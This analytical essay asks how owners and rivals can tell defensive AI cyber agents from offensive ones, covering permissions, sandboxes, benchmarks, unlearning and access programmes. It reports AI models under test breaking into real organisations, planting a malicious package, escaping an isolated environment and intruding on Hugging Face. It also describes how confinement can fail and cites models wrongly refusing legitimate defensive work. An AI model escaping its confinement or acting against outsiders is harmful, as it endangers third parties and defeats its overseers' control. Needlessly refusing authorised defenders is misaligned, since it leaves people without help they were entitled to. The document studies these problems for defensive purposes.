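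The results also depend on how the experimenter assigns types. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) gave models cooperative or selfish personalities and let them exchange signals before one-shot games. One model, Mistral Large, followed its assigned personality almost regardless of the game or the kind of message. Testing only a model like that would make visible arms look useless, even if other models paid close attention to them. Assigning types through payoffs instead of personalities would reduce this risk, as would testing several models.

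The experiment would also need more games than Chupilkin ran. If visibility reduced the share of games ending in war from 65% to 50%, then by a standard calculation it would take about 170 games in each version, compared with Chupilkin's 80, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

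## What would make a software agent's posture purely defensive?

In that experiment, the experimenter decides which purchases count as shields. Nobody does this for the owners of real agents, so they need their own tests, and Jervis's marks suggest four. Each mark is weaker in software because it depends on how someone has set up a computer rather than on a gun's weight or range.

### Four tests for software

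The most useful test is whether the agent can act outside its boundary. A fort cannot advance because it is a building, but an agent is confined by external limits, such as a firewall that drops its outgoing connections or the lack of a password for anyone else's machines. If those limits are removed, the agent may be able to act outside its boundary without any change to the agent itself.

A software boundary can also be crossed in ways that a frontier cannot. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how AI models under test got into the systems of real organisations. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, and 15 outside systems downloaded and ran it, so the model did not have to break into them first. An agent that can alter what its owner publishes or sells could reach other parties in the same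 way, even if it cannot connect to them directly.

Jervis treated dependence on surprise as a sign of attack. The equivalent test for software is whether a tool would still work if everyone knew about it, though this test wrongly flags honest defences that rely on secrets, such as passwords and decoys (fake servers that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them). A firewall would still work, but an exploit for a flaw unknown to the software's maker would soon fail because the maker would fix the flaw. A better test is whether the secret harms outsiders who keep to their own side of the boundary. Keeping a flaw secret leaves them exposed if they run the same software, while hiding a decoy does them no harm.

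Passing this test is weak evidence that an agent is purely defensive, because many attacks work without surprise. A published attack still works on every unpatched machine. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), a review of research on AI agents in cybersecurity, cites an experiment in which a simple agent exploited 87% of a set of recent, publicly catalogued flaws.

The third test is whether a tool helps to break other parties' defences. Jervis's comparison between French and German tanks applies quite well here. A bank's security team wants exploits to check its own network against attackers who have them, whereas an attacker would want them even if the bank had none. By that reasoning exploits are offensive, although many defenders have good reason to own some.

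The comparison with fortifications fails because different computer owners often run the same software. If two companies use the same web server, an agent that finds a flaw in its owner's copy has also found one in the other company's. Searching one's own software for flaws is about as defensive as an activity can be, yet it also reveals flaws in other people's systems. The risk to the other company depends on what the owner does with the discovery, particularly whether it tells the software's maker.

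Finally, an agent's posture is more defensive if it works only on systems whose owner has let it in. An agent that watches its owner's network depends on local help, as Jervis's guerrillas do. An administrator has to install it, send it the logs and give it an account on each machine. Nobody on a stranger's network would provide this help, so an agent that needs it is of little use for an attack.

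However, a password is easier to steal than a village's loyalty is to win, and an administrator's tool works just as well for a thief who has the administrator's account. An agent can also be admitted to too many networks. A security company's agent may run lawfully inside thousands of clients' networks and pass this test in every one, but if the company turned hostile, it could do far more damage with that agent than with one that nobody had let in.

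### Vaynman and Volpe's four attributes

An owner can apply these tests to its own agent, but a rival has to judge from outside. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examined what makes such judgements easy or hard. They compared 24 weapons technologies, from torpedoes to nuclear material, to explain why states manage to agree limits on some and not on others. Part of their answer is distinguishability, which they break down into four attributes:

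- *Physical properties* are observable features, such as size, that set one use apart from another.
- The *development pathway* is the process of making the technology, which may require special equipment for one of the uses.
- *Doctrine and deployment* cover how and where its owners use it.
- *Conversion speed* is how quickly they could turn one version into the other.

Vaynman and Volpe use these attributes to separate military uses from civilian ones. Using them to separate attack from defence is an extension, and the two distinctions do not always match. Vaynman and Volpe rate air defence as highly distinguishable, partly because civilian radar stations do not come with missiles. A neighbour can therefore tell that a missile battery belongs to an army, but not whether the army will use it to cover an advance, as Egypt did in 1973. Conversely, a commercial team that tests clients' networks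 by attacking them is plainly civilian but holds offensive tools. The four questions apply well enough to attack and defence, but the ratings may be different.

Vaynman and Volpe judge cyber weapons hard to distinguish on every attribute for the whole period from 1969 to 2020. One of their examples is Nmap, a free network-mapping program that attackers and defenders both use to look for weak points. AI agents have few additional features that would help distinguish them, with one partial exception.

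A model is a large file of numbers, and neither its size nor its format shows whether the owner wants to guard a network or break into one. The scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and way of planning, is more revealing. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security*, offensive agents increasingly have separate parts for scouting, planning and carrying out an attack, often with a database of exploits. Defensive agents tend to rely on a store of threat reports and past investigations. Someone who could read the code of both scaffolds could probably tell which was built for attack.

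The survey goes further and concludes that offensive power comes from the scaffold and not from the underlying model, because some agents complete tasks that the model refuses when a user asks directly. This conclusion is too strong, since a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. The survey itself cites researchers who argue that ordinary models already have enough skill to hack without an outside database. In any case, an owner can keep an offensive scaffold in another folder until they want to use it.

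**Development pathway.** Training for offensive and defensive uses overlaps heavily. Anthropic did not train its Claude Mythos Preview model on security tasks, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. To an observer, the whole process would have looked like an effort to build a better programmer. Anthropic says the abilities that make such models dangerous also make them valuable for repairing software.

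Researchers have built practice environments out of hacking competitions, and a developer that uses them is clearly teaching its model to attack. But defenders may want the same training, so using it does not show that a developer is an aggressor. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defenders need it because only offensive agents can match the scale of AI attackers. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) points out that an agent that excels at detecting threats and one that excels at writing exploits bring different benefits to different users. The next section discusses how far training can separate those skills.

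**Doctrine and deployment** are the exception. Few of the defensive agents in the survey work from start to finish without human approval, and those that can act usually do so only on low-risk tasks such as handling alerts. The survey attributes this to deliberate caution rather than a lack of ability. Offensive agents more often run on their own. Human approval alone is weak evidence that an agent is defensive, because a person can approve an attack, and defenders may drop the approval step if attacks become too fast for it. But the pattern shows that people already deploy similar models differently for attack and defence.

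The history of rockets suggests that deployment can make two uses of the same technology much easier to tell apart. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched satellites and tested missiles with the same boosters from the same sites, and American officials struggled to separate the two programmes. A decade later they could do so easily, because space rockets had grown larger and missiles had moved into hardened silos, while space rockets still flew from open pads. The change was mostly in where and how the Soviet Union kept each kind, since a rocket that could carry a satellite could still, in principle, carry a warhead.

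A silo was good evidence because it takes a long time to build. An agent's *conversion time*, the time it takes to switch from a defensive posture to an offensive one, can be a few seconds. The model already has the capability, and the owner can copy the tools from a disk and add a new credential as a line of text. An actual attack would take longer because the agent would still have to study its target, but much of that work is invisible to the target.

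A defensive posture gives useful warning only if

$$T_{\text{conversion}} > T_{\text{detection}} + T_{\text{response}}$$

where the terms on the right are the time a neighbour needs to notice that the change has begun and the time it then needs to prepare. If the neighbour checks once a day and needs two days to strengthen its defences, the conversion has to take more than three days. A conversion time of ten seconds would require the neighbour to notice and respond within ten seconds.

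Vaynman and Volpe note that their attributes can affect one another. Here, because an agent can be converted to offensive use quickly, the way it is deployed is weaker evidence of a defensive posture. Its current permissions may be clearly defensive, but a neighbour can't infer from them what the agent will be permitted to do later.

### One model with three sets of permissions

Suppose three owners use the same model to protect their networks but give their agents different permissions. The first agent can read its owner's systems and report to the owner's staff. The second can also change its owner's systems. The third can do all of this and also connect to any machine on the internet.

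| | (a) Read-only access | (b) Write access | (c) Unrestricted outbound access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | Can write exploits | Can write exploits | Can write exploits |
| **Use to its owner** | Finds intruders and flaws | Also blocks intruders and repairs flaws | Also investigates and pursues intruders elsewhere |
| **Can it act outside its boundary?** | No | Only through what the owner sends out | Yes |
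| **Can it use a secret flaw against others?** | Only if a person carries the exploit out | Only if a person carries it out or the owner's products do | Yes |
| **Can it break others' defences?** | Not directly | Not directly | Yes |
| **Does it work only where an owner has admitted it?** | Yes | Yes | No |

The capability row is the same for all three agents, so a rival that judged them by capability would reach the same verdict on each. The other rows differ only because the agents' permissions differ. Permissions can therefore distinguish defence from attack in cases where capabilities cannot.

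Commercial products already offer similar choices. OpenAI's *Permissions*, part of the manual for its coding agent Codex, describes three built-in profiles. One lets commands read files but not change them, another also lets them write inside a chosen workspace, and the third, labeled "danger-full-access", removes the local restrictions. OpenAI explains elsewhere in the manual that this third profile lifts the limits on both files and network connections. The profiles were designed to protect users from an agent's mistakes, not to reassure the users' rivals, but they show that the same agent can run under very different limits.

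Column (b) is less clear than it looks because the risk depends on the owner's business. An agent with write access to a bakery's own systems threatens nobody, but an agent with the same access at an accounting software company could slip malicious code into the next update and reach every customer. The software company's agent would then need to have no write access to the systems that build and ship the product.

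A subtler problem with column (a) is that a company's files often contain passwords and keys for its partners' systems, which an agent with access to every file can read. The agent can't use them without an outbound connection, but they shorten the conversion time because the owner has only one setting to change. Codex users can deny the agent access to particular files, including those where programmers usually keep such secrets. An observer should therefore count the credentials an agent can read as well as those its owner has issued to it.

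### What a permission needs to resemble a fixed gun

One objection is that permissions are too easy to change. For example, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's network access is off by default when it works on local files, but a user can turn it on by editing one line of a configuration file. If that setting is all that separates column (b) from column (c), a rival would be foolish to rely on it.

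This objection holds for ordinary settings, but some permissions may be less fragile. A gun at the stern of a merchant ship could reassure others because it was bolted in place whatever the crew wanted, other ships could see it, and moving it to the bow was slow. To offer the same reassurance, a permission would need to be enforced from outside the agent, visible to others, and slow to change.

Enforcement is the most advanced of the three. An instruction to the agent is not enough. In the incidents Anthropic investigated, the models were told in their prompt that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so they could still reach the internet. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave one of the same models internet access, and it took unauthorised actions there too, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security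 efforts* (2026).

A limit is stronger if it works even when the agent ignores it. Anthropic's coding agent can run inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that routes all network traffic through a program outside it. That program allows connections only to approved sites, and the operating system applies the same limits to any program the agent starts. OpenAI (2026) describes how it governs Codex on its staff's computers. Administrators set requirements that users cannot override, including a ban on running the agent without a sandbox. They also block some network destinations and require approval for unfamiliar ones. However, OpenAI lets a second AI agent approve some requests to cross the sandbox's boundary, so part of the enforcement depends on a model's judgement.

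An agent's capabilities still matter when its permissions are restricted, because a model that is good at finding flaws may find one in the software that confines it. According to Anthropic, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. An observer can learn more from an agent's permissions than from its capabilities only if the agent cannot break through the barrier that enforces them. For very capable models, this favours simple barriers, such as a machine with no outbound cable, over elaborate filters.

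Even a perfect barrier of this kind restrains only the agent and the staff who use it. The owner's administrators can still change the rules, and the owner is usually what worries a rival. Making the rules visible to rivals and slow to change would restrain the owner, but current products do little of either.

OpenAI records users' requests, approvals and blocked connections for the security team of the organisation running the agent, but a neighbour sees none of these records. Telling the neighbour which profile the agent uses would not help much because, as OpenAI's manual explains, an organisation and an individual user can each add rules to a profile without changing its name. The neighbour would need to see the combined rules in force. How an owner could prove what those rules are without exposing its network is a separate problem.

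Software can be changed quickly, so an owner would have to build in any delay deliberately. The owner could put a time lock on the agent's outbound rules, so that any loosening took effect three days after a public notice. The owner could also give an outside party a veto over changes, or use hardware that passes data in only one direction and has to be replaced by hand. All of these would hinder an honest owner who urgently needs a new connection during an attack. A sensible lock would therefore delay only changes that widen the agent's reach and let the owner tighten the rules at once.

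The hardest problem is that an owner can run more than one agent. A shipping line that wanted a gun at the bow had to refit a ship or buy another, but an owner can start a second copy of the same model, with different permissions, in minutes. Limits on a single agent are therefore weak evidence about its owner's posture. It would help to apply the limits at a gateway that all the owner's outbound traffic has to pass through, so that they cover every agent on the owner's network. The owner could still rent computers from another company and run an unrestricted copy there.

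## Can an AI model be good at cyber defence without being good at attack?

A model that could defend a network but not attack one would reassure outsiders more than any restriction on its permissions, because no change of settings could make it capable of attack. Such programs exist for narrow jobs, such as scoring log entries as normal or suspicious. But the models that are best at finding and repairing software flaws are also good at exploiting them, and researchers have no reliable way to remove one skill and keep the other.

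### From a flaw to an exploit

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) uses a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, to explain how knowledge of a flaw becomes an attack. A PHP function for reading compressed data handled errors badly, so it could write outside its own area of memory.

*Security analysis* identifies the type of flaw, its cause and the component that contains it. A *proof of concept* is an input or procedure that triggers the flaw to show that it is real. For the PHP flaw, it can simply crash the program while a memory-checking tool is running. An *exploit* goes further and gives the attacker something of value. The published exploit for this flaw opened a remote command line on an affected server.

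Patching can start after the analysis, because a programmer who knows which code mishandles the error does not need to know how to take over the server. The proof of concept then helps to check the repair, since it should crash the old version but not the new one. Detection can use any of these steps. A defender can use the analysis to decide which machines to watch, the proof of concept to see what a suspicious input looks like, and the exploit to see what an intruder might do next.

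A defender can therefore often stop before building an exploit, but an attacker has to do most of the same work as the defender. Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report of a flaw or from the patch that fixes it, which endangers anyone who has not yet installed the patch.

### How models perform at each step

The CyberDualEval benchmark tests models separately on these three steps. Its 430 tasks come from real software flaws and hacking competitions. In the analysis phase, an agent receives the source code and has to find and explain a flaw. In the proof-of-concept phase, it also receives a description of the flaw and has to trigger it. In the exploit phase, it gets the same materials and has to achieve an attacker's goal, such as running its own commands or retrieving private information. The agent starts afresh in each phase, so the 430 tasks give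 1,290 separate tests.

Saebo and colleagues count every analysis request as safe and every exploit request as risky. Proofs of concept differ in how much work they leave for an attacker, so three security experts scored them from 1 (most work left) to 4 (least). A proof that scores 1 only shows that the flaw is reachable, usually with a crash. One that scores 4 already does the damage, or would after a trivial change such as substituting a different command. The benchmark treats the 157 proofs with scores of 1 or 2 as safe and the other 273 as risky.

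Pairs of experts gave a proof the same score only 52.5% of the time, but they put it on the same side of the line 82.4% of the time. The line also matches a difference in danger. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash tried to write exploits for 27 flaws with a score of 4. It succeeded on 15 without help and on 26 when it started from a working proof of concept.

The table shows how ten models responded. The last column covers only the tasks whose results the researchers could check automatically.

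| Model | What it refused | Risky tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | All proofs of concept and exploits, and 5 of 430 analyses | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | All proofs of concept and exploits, and more of the analyses | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | All proofs of concept and exploits, and about half the analyses | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% of safe proofs of concept and 75.8% of risky ones | 21.6% |
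| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.8% of safe proofs of concept and 12.8% of risky ones | 41.4% |
| GLM 5.3, MiMo V2.6 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Between 0 and 10 of 1,290 requests | 59.3–63.6% |

No model separated safe proofs of concept from risky ones well, and Opus 4.8 refused the safe ones more often. The bottom row covers three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It is the most useful row for judging skill because refusals hardly affect it. These models completed 61.9 to 68.2% of the safe tasks and only a slightly smaller share of the risky ones. Each model had a single run, and the researchers could check only 401 of the 1,290 phases, so small differences mean little. But the results show no sign of a model that is strong at the defensive steps and weak at the offensive ones.

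The zeros in the table do not show that the other models lack offensive skill. Filters that the companies run alongside the seven closed models accounted for 99.5% of those models' refusals. In 12 cases, Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra had already produced a working proof of concept or exploit before the refusal. Such filters restrict what a model is allowed to do without reducing its capability. One advantage they have over settings controlled by the owner is that the owner cannot switch them off.

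### Training attackers to help defenders

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* argues that defenders should not want to separate defensive and offensive skills completely. According to the paper, criminals used to save tailored attacks for valuable targets because the work needed scarce, expensive experts. An agent can try thousands of targets at almost no extra cost, so attacks can be profitable even if they usually fail. Refusals and filters do not stop criminals who run their own open-weight models. Defenders who only search for flaws will end up with a long list and little idea of which ones an attacker would use, which they can learn by having an agent attack a copy of their own system.

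This shows that defenders need offensive skill, but not that every defensive agent needs it. The paper accepts this and proposes keeping offensive and defensive agents separate. Offensive agents would work only in cyber ranges, which are isolated replicas of real systems, and tamper-evident logs would record everything they do. Developers would turn the results into patches and tests, and use them to train defensive agents that only detect flaws, trace their causes and repair them. They would release only the defensive agents to the public.

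The paper reports no experiment with such a pair, and the CyberDualEval results give a reason for doubt. If developers build the repair agent from a general model that can already write exploits, "defence-only" describes its tools and instructions but not its capability. To lack that capability, the agent would have to come from a weaker model, or from one that had really lost the offensive skill.

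Outsiders could test the released agent but not inspect the range, which is closed by design. A rival that learned of the range would know only that its owner was training agents to break into realistic copies of computer systems, which is also how an attacker would rehearse. Knowing whose systems the range copied would help, because a defender has good reason to copy its own network but would find it hard to explain a copy of the rival's innocently. This clue is weak if both run the same commercial software.

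Releasing a repair agent would not distinguish a defender from an aggressor either, because an aggressor could release one too and keep its offensive agent. An independent auditor with access to the range's logs would learn much more.

### Removing offensive knowledge

Machine unlearning is meant to remove particular knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. It is difficult in cybersecurity because hacking and defence share vocabulary and concepts, so damaging a model's knowledge of one tends to damage its knowledge of the other. In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, Ronchetti (2026) tries to protect the harmless knowledge before trying to remove the harmful knowledge.

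A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations, and each layer multiplies them by a matrix of weights, *W*. An activation can be pictured as an arrow pointing in some direction. The method first feeds the model harmless requests that resemble hazardous ones and records the activations. It then finds the few directions that account for 95% of their strength. If the columns of a matrix *V* are those directions, each at right angles to the others and of length one, then

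$$P = I - VV^{T}$$

is a matrix that deletes the part of any activation lying along them. Next, the method trains the model to become worse at predicting passages from a collection of hacking texts, but lets each change in the weights, Δ*W*, act only through *P*. The layer's output for an activation *h* becomes

$$Wh + \Delta W\,Ph$$

For a harmless request that lies wholly along the protected directions, *Ph* is zero and the output stays the same. If harmless requests all pointed east and hazardous ones pointed north-east, the training could change only the model's response to the northward part of a hazardous request. This guarantee does not cover the remaining 5% or harmless requests unlike those in the sample.

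Ronchetti tested the method on four small open-weight models with three or four billion parameters each. The table gives results before and after unlearning at the 95% setting. The hacking quiz is multiple-choice, and guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Hazardous requests answered | Hacking quiz | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5% → 3.9% | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
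| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6% → 23.3% | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8% → 99.6% | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0% → 66.9% | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% |

After the training, Qwen refused hazardous requests far more often but did almost as well on the quiz as before, so it still had the knowledge. SmolLM almost never refused anything before the training, and that did not change. Ronchetti concludes that the training mostly strengthens a model's existing tendency to refuse. Only Granite lost much hacking knowledge, and it also lost much of its general knowledge.

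All four models still answered at least 99.8% of the harmless requests. This figure counts any response that is not a refusal, regardless of quality, so the experiment does not show that the models kept their defensive skill.

Two further tests on Qwen measured how easily the effect could be undone. In the first, showing the model one harmless question and answer before a hazardous request raised its compliance rate from 1.5% to 15.8%. In the second, 100 steps of further training on hacking texts did not restore its quiz score, whereas a model that had undergone ordinary unlearning regained half of its lost points within 30 steps. However, Qwen's score had fallen by only about one percentage point, so there was little to restore.

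The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj et al., 2026) distinguishes three results that people call unlearning. With *behavioural suppression*, the model stops producing the unwanted answers under ordinary questioning. With *attenuation*, the knowledge becomes weaker inside the model but remains partly recoverable. *True forgetting* makes the model equivalent to one that never saw the material. The survey finds that none of the methods reviewed achieves true forgetting, which it argues is necessary for hazardous knowledge.

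Their strongest evidence is an experiment by Lucki and colleagues on a model that had supposedly unlearned hazardous biological knowledge. The experimenters changed how signals passed through the model, without altering its weights, and raised its test score to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before the unlearning. Ordinary questioning alone would not have shown that the knowledge was still recoverable.

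The difference between suppression and forgetting matters especially when the user is a rival. Suppression may stop a member of the public who can only type requests. A rival that owns an agent built on an open-weight model has the weights, so it can retrain the model, alter its internal signals or go back to the original copy. Shankar and colleagues say that only true forgetting protects against someone with that access.

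Even true forgetting might not be enough, because it removes the effect of particular texts, but a model can work out an attack it has never read about. Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, became good at attack without special security training. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* makes the same objection to filtering exploits out of training data. To remove the skill itself, a developer might have to make the model a worse programmer, which would also make it worse at repairing software.

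### What happens when models judge by wording

If the skill has to stay in the model, a company can still try to make the model refuse requests to use it for attack. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines how such refusals affect defenders. The researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models. They collected 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a defender in an authorised exercise, so any refusal was a mistake.

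The three models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. They refused 30.5% of those containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", 2.72 times the 11.2% rate for the rest. They refused requests about hardening, which means changing a system's settings to make it harder to attack, most often, at 43.8%. They refused 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software and none of those to analyse logs. The models date from 2024, so these rates are out of date, but the reasons for the errors are still instructive.

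The 2.72 figure does not prove that the words themselves caused the refusals. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups of requests as equivalent in meaning, but they sorted them by keyword, and requests that mention exploits may also ask for riskier things. Their test of stated authorisation is more convincing. Students who said they were defenders or that the exercise was authorised were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for those who did not. When the researchers removed these statements from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7%.

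Anyone can claim to be authorised, so the claim is poor evidence of honesty. But it should raise suspicion only if attackers make it more often than honest users do. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned this pattern, because people trying to trick a model often pretend to be security researchers. It is still perverse that a defender can raise suspicion by truthfully claiming authorisation.

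The researchers tried to predict refusals from different features of the requests, using a score on which 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Keywords and claims of authorisation scored 0.572, while a numerical summary of each request's overall meaning scored 0.827, so the models were not simply matching a list of forbidden words. They seem to have refused whatever resembled harmful material, and defenders' questions resemble it because they are about attacks. A more sophisticated measure of resemblance would not solve this problem.

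Newer models still respond inconsistently to a user's explanation. Saebo and colleagues added four plausible introductions to requests from 50 of their tasks, including one from a student and one from a security engineer. GPT-6.1 Sol hardly changed its behaviour. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 53.4% of safe requests with no introduction and 37.0% when the user claimed to be a student. GPT-5.6 Terra's refusal rate for risky requests fell from 54.5% to 20.8% with one of the introductions.

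Mistaken refusals can matter in a real emergency. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Saebo and colleagues, Hugging Face tried to use leading commercial models in its response, but the models refused critical defensive work, so the company switched to open-weight models.

### Judging the action instead

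In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose judging a request by what it would do and ignoring what users say about their purpose. They gave three leading models two requests to search a company's cloud storage for passwords, download them and erase the access logs. The requests differed only in their introductions, but all three models refused one and carried out the other.

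The framework rates a request on five points: how much of an attack it would complete, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise the work needs, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users make such requests. A company can then set its own rules, such as allowing only requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit.

The rating for the first point can rise across requests about the same code. Checking private code for unused imports contributes nothing to an attack. Checking it for common security flaws contributes a little, and writing exploits for those flaws contributes much more. Finding other people's machines with the same flaws and running the exploits against them is nearly the whole attack. Jervis judged weapons in much the same way.

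Linder and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in the method. An attacker can split a job into many small requests that each look harmless. And some requests, such as testing a company's defences by attacking them, have the same content whether or not the company has agreed. For those, they suggest giving verified users more freedom than anonymous ones.

### Access by user and task

Anthropic reaches a similar conclusion in its rules for Claude Fable 5, a model for the general public. The rules divide cyber work into four categories. *Prohibited* work, such as making ransomware, helps attackers far more than defenders. *High-risk dual use* includes exploit development and penetration testing, which means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. Anthropic says that only who is doing the work, and with what authority, separates legitimate from harmful uses in this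 category. It says it will block these requests until it has better ways to limit access to trusted users. *Low-risk dual use* includes scanning public systems, and *benign* work includes patching and log analysis.

One of these limits changes as other widely available models improve. Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that those models cannot find, but sees a benefit in letting it find flaws that they can. The filters also deliberately block some harmless requests to leave a margin for error.

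OpenAI and Anthropic first took different approaches to trusted users. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a programme based on users' identity, noting that a request to find flaws in "my code" could serve either defence or attack. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's wider access with Anthropic's decision to give Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations. OpenAI's current programme and the one described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* are much more alike.

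| Level | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **No special approval** | Secure code review, threat modelling and patching | Code review, patching known flaws and sorting security alerts |
| **Defensive work** | *Daybreak Blue*: malware analysis, incident response, assessing flaws and checking patches | *Defense Access*: much the same work, including confirming that flaws are real |
| **Authorised attack** | *Daybreak Red*: penetration testing and exploit development, normally for organisations only | *Red Team Access*: much the same work, for organisations only, with up to 75 users |
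| **Further approval** | GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, for some Red members | *Specialized Access*: testing critical systems such as power grids, with up to 25 users |

Both companies let individuals apply for the defensive level after proving their identity. For Red Team Access, Anthropic also asks for evidence such as professional accreditation or past test reports. It reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government. Anthropic still forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage at every level of its programme. Members of OpenAI's programme may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test.

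OpenAI reduces refusals on its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, only for Red members. Blue members, who have the defensive level of access, get the standard safeguards on these models. This suggests that OpenAI cannot yet loosen the safeguards on its most capable models for defence without also loosening them for attack.

An organisation with only the defensive level would give outsiders some evidence of restraint, because a company with no stake in the rivalry between them would be enforcing the limit. But neither company's programme description mentions a way for outsiders to look up a member's level. An organisation can also hold several levels at once and assign them to different teams. Even a low level doesn't show that an organisation lacks offensive tools, because it could run an open-weight model on its own computers, where neither company's filters apply.

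## Which cyber defence permissions can be told apart from preparation to attack?

When no AI company's filters apply to an agent, outsiders have to judge it by what its owner lets it do outside the owner's own network. Governments faced this problem before AI agents existed, because their security services had to decide how far to go in defending a network.

In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), Ben Buchanan, then a researcher at Harvard University, argues that states break into rivals' networks for defence as well as attack, and that a state that discovers an intrusion usually cannot tell which purpose it serves. He drew on documents that Edward Snowden leaked from the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency.

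In a short summary of the book, Buchanan argues that a damaging, precisely aimed cyberattack takes long preparation. Much of this usually has to happen inside the target's network, because the attacker must study the system before writing code to disrupt it. A state that merely wants the option of attacking in a future war therefore has to break in now. Buchanan adds that defenders also have a reason to break in, since a rival's computers hold evidence of its plans, and that every intrusion into an important network endangers its owner, whatever the motive. For example, the attackers who wiped computers at the oil company Aramco and at Sony needed no more access than a defensive intruder has.

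### How the NSA hacked the hackers

The NSA used the code name BYZANTINE CANDOR for a group of Chinese hackers who were breaking into American networks. According to Buchanan, the agency's defenders asked its own hacking unit for help. The unit first got into machines that the Chinese hackers were using as relays, where it could watch them. It then broke into five computers from which they launched their operations, and found the source code of new hacking tools and information about future targets, including biographies of senior White House officials. Defenders could use this to recognise and block an attack before it arrived.

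If the Chinese operators had noticed the intrusion, they would have found an American intruder reading their files and copying their tools. Someone planning to sabotage the same computers would have begun the same way. Buchanan points out that soldiers stationed on a rival's territory could also give early warning, but that stationing them there would still be an invasion. States tolerate espionage more readily, but an intruder who came to watch a network can start damaging it without breaking in again.

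### Why the usual remedies work poorly

Nye, Kollars and colleagues (2018) debate Buchanan's book with him in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 6*. One reviewer, Rebecca Slayton, lists four conditions that might ease a security dilemma and summarises why Buchanan thinks each fails in cyberspace.

The first is a defensive advantage. Slayton thinks that whether attackers or defenders have the upper hand varies from case to case. A network connected to the internet is much easier to get into than a physically isolated one in a hostile country, so the balance depends on which two parties are involved. Buchanan replies that many officials believe attackers have the upper hand, and that this belief matters more than the truth, as it did before the First World War.

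Jervis's distinguishability fails because offensive and defensive intrusions often differ only in the intruder's intention. Arms control fails largely because nobody can verify compliance. Kello (2017), in *The Security Dilemma of Cyberspace*, notes that code is hard to verify because it has almost no mass. Satellites can observe troops from a distance, but he argues that learning what a rival's hackers can do requires an intrusion. Trying to verify restraint would therefore cause the alarm that the agreement is meant to prevent. Some scholars expect democracies to reassure each other because their politics are open, but Buchanan objects that a state too confident in its own political system may make the security dilemma worse.

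He suggests stronger basic defences, more trust between the leading powers, and costly signals such as disclosing secret software flaws. Disclosure fits Kydd's model well, because a state that discloses a flaw gives up a means of attack that an aggressor would want to keep.

Another reviewer, Jon Lindsay, doubts that misread intrusions lead to war, and none has so far. In American war games that he cites, players avoided cyber operations early in a crisis because they seemed too provocative, and later because they seemed too weak. Buchanan accepts that no state has answered a cyberattack with a military strike, but he points to an episode in 1998, when three teenagers and a 20-year-old broke into American military networks for fun, and senior officials feared that the intrusions were the prelude to a crippling attack by Saddam Hussein's hackers.

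A company that misreads an intrusion might cut off a partner or retaliate. For most owners of AI agents, this is a greater danger than war, since it takes much less provocation. Buchanan notes that companies, unlike governments, cannot legally hack back after a breach. This makes companies easier to judge than states in one respect, because a company that lets its agent enter other people's computers without their agreement has few innocent explanations.

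### Eight permissions in order of reach

The table starts with permissions that affect only the owner's systems and ends with those that affect other people's. The order and the restrictions are inferences, and nobody has tested them on real neighbours.

| Permission | What a neighbour observes | Innocent explanation | Hostile explanation | Restriction that would remove the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
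| **Patch one's own code** | Usually nothing | Repairing a flaw | Fixing a flaw at home while saving it for use against others | Report every new flaw to the software's maker |
| **Filter traffic** | Failed or slow connections | Blocking a hijacked machine | Cutting off a competitor or tampering with its traffic | Let the filter discard traffic but not alter or add to it, and give reasons for long blocks |
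| **Isolate one's own machines** | A shared service stops | Containing an intruder | Withholding the service | Notify partners and require a person's approval for shared machines |
| **Change credentials** | Its login stops working | Shutting out a thief | Locking a partner out of joint data | Change only credentials the owner issued, and replace partners' promptly |
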